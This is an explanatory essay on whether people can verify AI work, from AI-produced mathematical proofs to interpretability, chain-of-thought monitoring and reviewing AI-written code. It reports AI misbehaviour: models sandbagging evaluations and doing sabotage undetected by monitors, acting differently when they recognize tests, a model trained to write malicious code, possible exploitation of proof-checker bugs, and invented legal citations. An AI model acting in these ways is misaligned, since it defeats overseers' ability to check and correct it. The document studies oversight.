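Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, nearly every point has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. Using larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways gives more pairs, but the gain grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better: the number of pairs would stay below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1, once n was large enough.

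In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős (*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

People can check this result only by following the argument, which constructs the points with tools from algebraic number theory that most specialists in this kind of geometry do not use. Drawing points and counting pairs cannot confirm it, because the claim covers infinitely many n and the guaranteed n^1.014 pairs exceed 8n only when n is greater than 10⁶⁴.

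Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* puts the model's output at about 125 pages. That figure may cover more than the proof, because OpenAI published the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning as separate files. Jacob Tsimerman, one of nine outside mathematicians who studied the result, said he would have had a headache by page 12. The nine wrote a 19-page companion, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Much of it is their comments, and the proof takes only a few pages for a reader who has taken a first graduate course in algebraic number theory.

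In the companion, Alon and colleagues summarize the model's proof and also present an easier one. The model had used several primes and had to carefully balance how many it used against other quantities. After reading its proof, Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. Anyone who wants to know whether Erdős was wrong can now check the shorter argument and ignore the original. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, also considers the original completely valid.

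The members of the group differed in how much they could check. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew the relevant number theory, soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. He could presumably acquire that background, so his difficulty comes from specialization rather than a limit of the human mind.

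Victor Wang thought participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the digested proof had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that the published success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### The Jacobian conjecture

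Two months later, another AI system helped refute a conjecture with a counterexample that one person can check in an afternoon. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which compute each coordinate of a new point by adding and multiplying the coordinates of an old one. For example, one polynomial map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and a second undoes it by taking (a, b) to (a − b², b).

The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number computed from the rates at which each new coordinate changes with each old one. For real coordinates, its size is the factor by which the map scales small areas or volumes. For the map above, it is 1 everywhere. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Such a map never folds or flattens the space near any point, so it seemed reasonable to expect that it would always have an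 inverse.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. It is 216 characters long, according to Hindustan Times. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes it as three formulas:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

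f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To show that the map has no inverse, it is enough to find two points that it sends to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so no inverse exists.

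It takes a little more work to show that the determinant is constant. Let u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x is not zero, the formulas become

f₁ = (u + u² − gu³)/x²

f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x

f₃ = gx.

The determinant of a map made in two stages is the product of the determinants of the stages:

1. Replacing (x, y, z) by (x, u, g) has determinant 1 × x × (−x²) = −x³.
2. Going from (x, u, g) to (f₁, f₂, f₃) has determinant [g(−3u² − 2u³ + 3gu⁴) + 2 + 3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴]/x³. Everything except the 2 cancels, which leaves 2/x³.
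3. The product is −x³ × 2/x³ = −2.

The determinant of a polynomial map is itself a polynomial. Since it equals −2 wherever x is not zero, it must equal −2 everywhere, and Keller's conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

As with the tesseract, people can do the calculations without picturing the space, which has three complex dimensions. Readers can also catch small errors in what others write about the map. For example, *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the degree of f₃ as 5, but its highest-degree term, x³z, has degree 4.

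The calculation proves that the example works but does not explain why. Mathematicians found an explanation within days. Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric one, published on 23 July, that starts from the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that takes a tangent and a distance along it to a point on the plane reaches each such point twice. The curve behind Alpöge's example has three tangents through a typical point. The tangent map folds the plane along the curve, and the rest of the construction pushes this fold out to infinity, where it does not affect the determinant.

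*A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) used the example to refute a related conjecture before the end of July. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) pointed out that f₃ factorizes as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and that no formula in an invertible polynomial map can be factorized.

Both conjectures were false, but checking one refutation was very different from checking the other. One example is enough to refute Keller's conjecture, and that example happens to be small. Refuting Erdős's conjecture requires arrangements of unlimited size, so it needs a general argument. The length of a result therefore depends partly on the question, and asking an AI system for a shorter one may not always help.

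### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

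People have needed much longer to understand the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians had learned very little from its 166 pages. They believed it was correct, mainly because Lean had accepted the formal version. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the proof, and said that understanding had been the reason for working on the problem.

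This is a clear case of verification without understanding, but it is weak evidence of a limit on human cognition. Two weeks is a short time to study 166 pages, and many of the complaints were about the writing. Gómez-Serrano expected the proof to help the field after serious rewriting, and rewriting had already made the unit distance proof much easier to follow.

As of September, the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the solution as controversial, partly because Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a closely related problem, accuse OpenAI of using their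 ideas. OpenAI denies this.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

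OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but the share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have examined most of the manuscripts in a day.

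Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. In Alpöge's example, anyone would notice a sign error at once, because if the last sign in f₃ were a plus, the second point would give 13 instead of 0. In a long proof, a reader may have to redo the line that contains the error to find it.

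About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 215 lack one. OpenAI had formalized all ten of the results it announced in August, so its formal checking has not kept up with its model's output. The company has warned that results without a formal proof may contain errors and promised to add more proofs in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

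Mathematicians have also begun to examine the collection, mostly in small parts:

- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof.
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.
- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him.
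- Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

OpenAI also consulted an advisory group of mathematicians. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that this group confirmed the results, but International Business Times says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the group's task is to advise on how AI companies present and release their results.

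Little had changed by the end of November, when Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs and that three manuscripts had been withdrawn. More than half therefore relied on arguments that no proof checker had confirmed. Hindustan Times had already warned in August that there would not be nine spare mathematicians for every result. Assigning nine to each of the 215 results without formal proofs would mean more than 1,900 assignments. A single expert may be enough for a short proof, but someone still has to find that expert and persuade them to read it.

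### What a proof checker leaves to people

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions by permitted steps. Pesce argues in *Limits and Methods* that a proof checker works the same way however intelligent the proof's author is, but that people may no longer understand what it has verified or be able to judge whether the result was worth proving.

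People still have to find out what the proof assumes. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a step the writer left unproved, but a proof without it can still rely on outside results that its writer entered as assumptions. Quartz reported that the formal proofs OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry" marks, and took this to mean that every step was fully verified.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the unit distance disproof with 14,831 lines and no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), but it assumes two earlier theorems from number theory. The researchers compared the wording of both theorems with the published sources by hand. An independent formal version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems, so agreement between the versions is no evidence that the theorems are stated correctly. Both theorems are well established, and Lean can list every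 assumption behind a result, so this gap is small and easy to see.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wrote the unit distance conjecture in Lean but forgot to require that the n points be distinct. A model could then place half of them at one spot and half at another one unit away. This gives n²/4 pairs one unit apart, far more than Erdős thought possible, and Lean would accept the "disproof". Even a carefully written statement can mislead a reader who does not know the system's conventions. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/x = 0 for some x.

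Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a statement and its definitions may fill a page when the proof fills thousands of lines, but it still takes expertise. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* notes that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the Clay Institute's official problem, and that a smooth external force acts on the fluid in its solution. Statements C and D, which say that a flow can break down, allow such a force, so a correct proof of either one would settle the prize question. It would not by itself show that a flow can break down without an external force, though many readers of the announcement may have thought it did.

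The checker may also contain a mistake. "Coq Coq Correct!" (Sozeau et al., 2020) noted that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the checker Gonthier used. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI system trained to get proofs past a checker might find one and exploit it. A second, independently written checker makes this much less likely.

A formal proof changes what people have to judge. They no longer have to follow 166 pages, but they still have to read the statement, the definitions and the list of assumptions. This reading matters more when a model writes both the statement and the proof. Mathematicians can reduce the risk of a wrong statement by agreeing on the formal version before the search for a proof begins.

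### Tao on absorbing proofs

In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that his field faced a crisis over its values and practices. As Hindustan Times recounts his talk, a proof passes through five stages: someone generates it, verifies it, explains it and publishes it, and finally the field "canonicalises" it, meaning that mathematicians connect it to earlier knowledge, argue about it, teach it and come to rely on it. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the one that AI tools can do least to speed up. He calls the result of producing proofs faster than people can absorb them "proof indigestion".

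The results of 2026 reached different stages. Alpöge's example was explained four days after it was announced, and other mathematicians were using it before the month ended. It took nine people to explain the unit distance proof. The Navier–Stokes proof passed a machine check but went no further, because few people could explain it. Most of the 722 manuscripts have been published without anyone finishing the stages that normally come before publication.

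Mathematicians verify a result partly by coming to understand it. When they teach a theorem, apply it to new cases or look for a simpler proof, they have many chances to notice an error. Heawood found Kempe's error while studying the problem for himself. People who accept a result without understanding it lose these chances. This matters less for a result with a formal proof, although a misleading formal statement of the theorem could also go unnoticed for longer.

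Formal proof and understanding can also help each other. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked mathematicians who use Lean to check one of his proofs, which he was not sure about. They confirmed the critical part in about six months. Scholze said that answering their questions taught him what made his argument work. A model did the 17 hours of formal work on the Navier–Stokes proof, so there was no such conversation.

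### Fields without formal proof

OpenAI describes mathematics as a particularly clear test of reasoning because its problems are precise and people can check potential proofs. Most work that overseers check lacks these advantages. Everyone accepts the exact meaning of "every map needs at most four colours", but doctors may disagree about what "the best treatment for the patient" means because they weigh a longer life against the side effects differently, and a proof checker cannot settle that disagreement.

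Even a precise question may depend on facts about the world. A program could prove that a prescription follows the dosing rules for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. If the patient actually weighs 50 kilograms, the proof is still valid but the dose may be too high. Someone must weigh the patient, and researchers must have tested the dosing rules in trials.

Lawyers can check some parts of an AI system's work mechanically, but not the parts that need the most judgement. By 9 June 2026, a database cited by Hindustan Times had recorded 1,598 court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. A search of court records would expose an invented case but would not show whether a real case supports the argument, which is the question competent lawyers are most likely to dispute.

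Mathematicians can also wait longer for verification than overseers of AI systems, who usually have a deadline. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture came 16 years after Hales announced his proof, and the uncertainty in the meantime harmed nobody.

Some of what worked in mathematics might work elsewhere. Overseers can ask an AI system for evidence that is quick to test, like the date on which the payroll program failed, instead of a long argument. Experts can rewrite a long analysis in their own terms, as the nine mathematicians did, and use that version instead. However, the mathematicians could check whether the rewritten proof was correct. A doctor who rewrites an AI system's reasoning about a diagnosis may produce a clearer version that is still wrong, and may not find out until the patient's next scan.

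## Evidence from examining the models themselves

Mathematicians can check a proof without examining the system that produced it, but to judge whether a model would plant a weakness in a customer's software, people have to examine the model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes out and its behaviour in tests. Researchers can read more of the internal activity than they could a few years ago, but written reasoning and test behaviour have become less reliable as evidence. Better tools for examining models would still be of little use if people could not form the concepts that a model uses.

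### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess has provided the closest thing to an experimental test of cognitive closure. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. If it uses concepts that people lack, researchers can try to teach those concepts to the best human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters who had all won a world championship title.

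AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights for combining these numbers into a score. To find one, they compared a line of play AlphaZero had chosen with worse lines it had considered, and looked for weights, most of them zero, that scored the chosen line higher at every move. A concept of attacking the king, for example, would give higher scores to lines that built up an attack.

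Many of the candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they kept a concept only if an early version of AlphaZero, which had not learned the concept, could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they removed concepts that AlphaZero's games did not consistently represent better than human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

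The grandmasters then went through three phases:

1. They tried to solve puzzles in which the right answer was the move AlphaZero preferred.
2. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters or told them which puzzles belonged together. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where a black pawn advanced to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made the seemingly wasted move worthwhile. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

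| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average. The improvement is therefore probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

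The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons could simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, lessons on one concept worked better than lessons on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have allowed the same comparison, but very few players are this strong.

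*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That fairly describes what the grandmasters learned, but the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn, because it tested only a few of the concepts that had passed the filters, and the method finds only concepts that a weighted sum can represent. McGinn's thesis concerns concepts that people could not build from the ones they have, whereas the new concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and none of the 13 was clearly of the kind he means. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts, but this is not evidence of closure, because they had limited time and only four puzzles per concept in each phase.

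The grandmasters learned to use ideas that nobody had put into words, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture them. An overseer with this kind of knowledge could anticipate what a system will do but not write down a rule for others to check.

### Whether AI concepts translate into human ones

People will find it easier to interpret a model that has learned concepts like their own. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

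The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, would predict this. He proposed that most physical systems have a short summary of everything about them that matters at a distance, that human concepts are largely such summaries, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones. To forecast the weather, for example, a person or a machine needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air but not the position of every molecule.

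Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, then tosses it 200 times. Anyone who sees either the first 100 tosses or the last 100 can almost certainly tell which kind of coin it is. Once they know the kind, the first 100 tosses don't help them predict the last 100. Now suppose another mind predicts the tosses equally well using a hidden factor F of its own, which also accounts for everything the two halves have in common. It must be possible to work out the kind of coin from F. Otherwise, someone who knew F could still learn the kind of coin from the first 100 tosses and use it to predict the last 100 better, which would mean that F didn't account for everything the two halves have in common.

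The theorem suggests that translation is likely for things that leave many separate traces. It is less helpful for a model's intentions, which might leave no trace in its behaviour until an opportunity arises. It also assumes that both minds make the same predictions, so it does not cover an AI system that predicts much better than people do.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They argue that it seemed to narrow while models were approaching human performance, but that a system that surpasses people can do things people do not know how to do. Such performance does not prove that the system has new concepts, because it can also come from computing power alone, as Schut and colleagues point out.

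Even if a system does represent what people want to know, they may be unable to get it to tell them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief has deceived the camera, people who look at the picture will think the diamond is safe, although the system's internal model of the vault may contain the information that it has gone. People could train the system to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding correct answers. But they can judge only the answers that they can check, and two very different habits would earn the same reward:

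- giving the answer that the system's own model of the vault supports
- giving the answer that a person looking at the camera picture would believe

The two answers differ only when the picture misleads people, which is when they most need the truth.

The problem is harder when the system's model of the world differs from a person's. The system might represent the vault as particles, with no part that corresponds to "the diamond", and someone would then have to work out which facts about the particles mean that the diamond is there. Christiano and his colleagues did not find a general solution. The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods for finding concepts without human labels should work on superhuman systems and help in typical cases. The AlphaZero study used such a method, but in a field where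 people can test an unfamiliar idea by seeing whether it wins games.

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) is more pessimistic about translation. She argues that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaZero and language models, involves procedures that people currently have no adequate mental representation of. She calls human and machine thinking incommensurable, a term from the philosophy of science for rival theories that lack a common measure. She therefore sees explaining a neural network as a problem of representation and communication.

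Fazi's claim about what is currently known is much weaker than a claim of closure. The correspondences McGrath and colleagues found also suggest that human and machine concepts overlap at least partly. Thomas Kuhn, who made the term "incommensurability" famous, thought scientists could still compare incommensurable theories by asking which one predicts better.

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries more about AI systems' discoveries than about their internal workings. He argues that AI systems may do science with concepts that do not map onto human ones, particularly once they form their own research communities. He wants researchers to build a "translation layer" of systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them. He also says that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, but his own example of metformin suggests that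 this is too strong, because doctors have prescribed this diabetes drug for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people coin new words for machine concepts instead of borrowing existing ones. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a single unit in one of its networks tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar label like this encourages people to assume that the unit measures exactly what they mean by sentiment, and that a new word would remind them that it might not.

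One objection to new words is that people can already describe an unfamiliar concept at length using existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but they compare relying on such descriptions to having to define a house every time one wants to mention one. If people can describe a concept, however long the description, representational closure does not apply to it, and the new word only saves time.

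The researchers create a new word by adding it to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produce the kind of answer found in a set of examples. They used this method to make a word for what Gemma, a Google model, itself treats as a good answer. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for extremely not "good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not "good", Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest.

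In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what the new words meant. It described them in English, although its training for these words had not included any descriptions. To test a description, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way as they did with the word. This lets people check a model's account of a concept against its behavior.

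Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers. Gemma's longer descriptions of the words produced 83%, and the best single synonym for each word produced 39%. One new word made Gemma use "like" as often as in the examples, but Gemma's description of that word produced only 32% of the effect.

People had chosen all seven concepts, so they already knew what a good description should contain. For a concept that nobody understands, a description could pass the test and still mislead its readers. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that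 "lack" means "brief". The result suggests that models may share associations that people do not have, although two models from one company may also have had similar training.

### Reading a model's internal representations

A person can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain activity that keeps them upright as they read, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a study of the company's Claude models. In the study itself, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model's internal activity represents concepts that the model can put into words and use in reasoning. They found these representations with an instrument called the Jacobian lens, which works in three steps:

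1. For each layer of the network, calculate how a small change in its activity would alter the chance that each word in the vocabulary appears in the output, now or later.
2. Average the results over 1,000 texts, which gives a pattern of activity for each word that tends to lead to that word.
3. Compare the model's activity at a particular moment with all these patterns, and list the words that match best.

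The list can include words that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. Its output contained only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. When the model read a program with a bug, or search results containing an attempt to manipulate it, the lens showed that it had registered the problem.

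The words on the list also affect what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model named rugby. In a larger test, they split each concept's representation into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but replacing it with another concept's readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

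This is useful for verification because a model's output may not reveal what it is disposed to do. Developers had trained one of the models in the study to write malicious code, and the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew about the fault. An overseer who didn't would have to notice these words among a great many others, and a disposition that developed by accident might leave fainter signs.

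The absence of a suspicious word is weaker evidence. The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's total activity. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a text that needed an adjective next, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear on the lens's list. The word appeared only when they asked what part of speech would come next.

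Other tools may reach more of this activity, so as far as anyone knows, the gap is a limit of the tools used so far. It still affects decisions about models in use today. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who approves a model should state what they do not understand about it and whether that matters. Someone who relied on the lens would have to include most of the model's internal activity in that statement.

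### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can check it for signs of misconduct or have another model do so. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. It is fragile because a model can work something out without writing it down, as Claude did with 3² − 2.

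When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI called the decline "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline affected outputs of most lengths.

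According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers instructed the model, Astra, to avoid detection. Under those conditions, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors catching it, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary text. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

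OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This result is hard to interpret if the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, because it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitor also caught 80% of Astra's cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it caught only 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. Records of the files and commands each model used could help settle which is true, because they do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

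Developers' choices also affect how much reasoning a model writes down. Fortune (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning before producing any text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If developers can keep reasoning readable by choosing a different design, its loss results from their design choices rather than from a limit of the human mind.

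### Evaluation awareness

Overseers can also judge a model by how it behaves in tests, but the results mean less if the model can recognize a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, or recognition of being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured it from the model's written reasoning, so the figures exclude any recognition it did not write down.

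*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding important information from a user. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

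Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognize and in none of those it does. If it recognizes a share r of all tests, its chance of passing 100 of them is

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰.

The chance that the tests fail to expose the model is 0.6% if it recognizes none of them, 1.7% if it recognizes 20.6%, 61% if it recognizes 90%, and 100% if it recognizes them all. Recognizing 20.6% of the tests, as in the experimental run, would therefore do little to weaken a large set of them, as long as the model was no more likely to recognize the tests that would otherwise have exposed it than the others.

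A dangerous model that recognizes every test and behaves safely during it will have the same test record as a safe model. Neither a human nor a far more intelligent machine could tell the two apart from those records alone. A restaurant inspector has the same difficulty with a kitchen that is clean only when it expects him, though he can get around this by visiting unannounced.

Because an AI system may recognize when it is being tested, overseers can make tests more realistic, monitor the system in ordinary use, or examine its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens readout of Claude's internal activity during alignment tests. When they suppressed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that the tests had not revealed. Overseers with the right access and tools can therefore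 find evidence that is missing from records of a model's behaviour.

Interfering with a model's internal activity might cause behaviour that would never otherwise occur, so a bad result calls for further investigation but does not prove that the model is dangerous. A good result does not prove that the model is safe either, because the model might also represent the test in a way that the lens cannot detect.

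Evaluation awareness would expose a limit of human cognition if people had full access to a model and instruments that covered all its activity, and still could not understand what they found. Nobody has both yet, and most people outside the leading AI companies cannot even apply the Jacobian lens to those companies' models, because the lens requires access to their internals.

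## Overseers at work: time, skill, access and faulty tests

In an experiment, a researcher decides how many answers each person checks and how long they have. At work, the amount to check depends on how fast colleagues and machines produce it, and there may be no time set aside for checking.

### Doubling the number of changes to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many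 as in early 2025.

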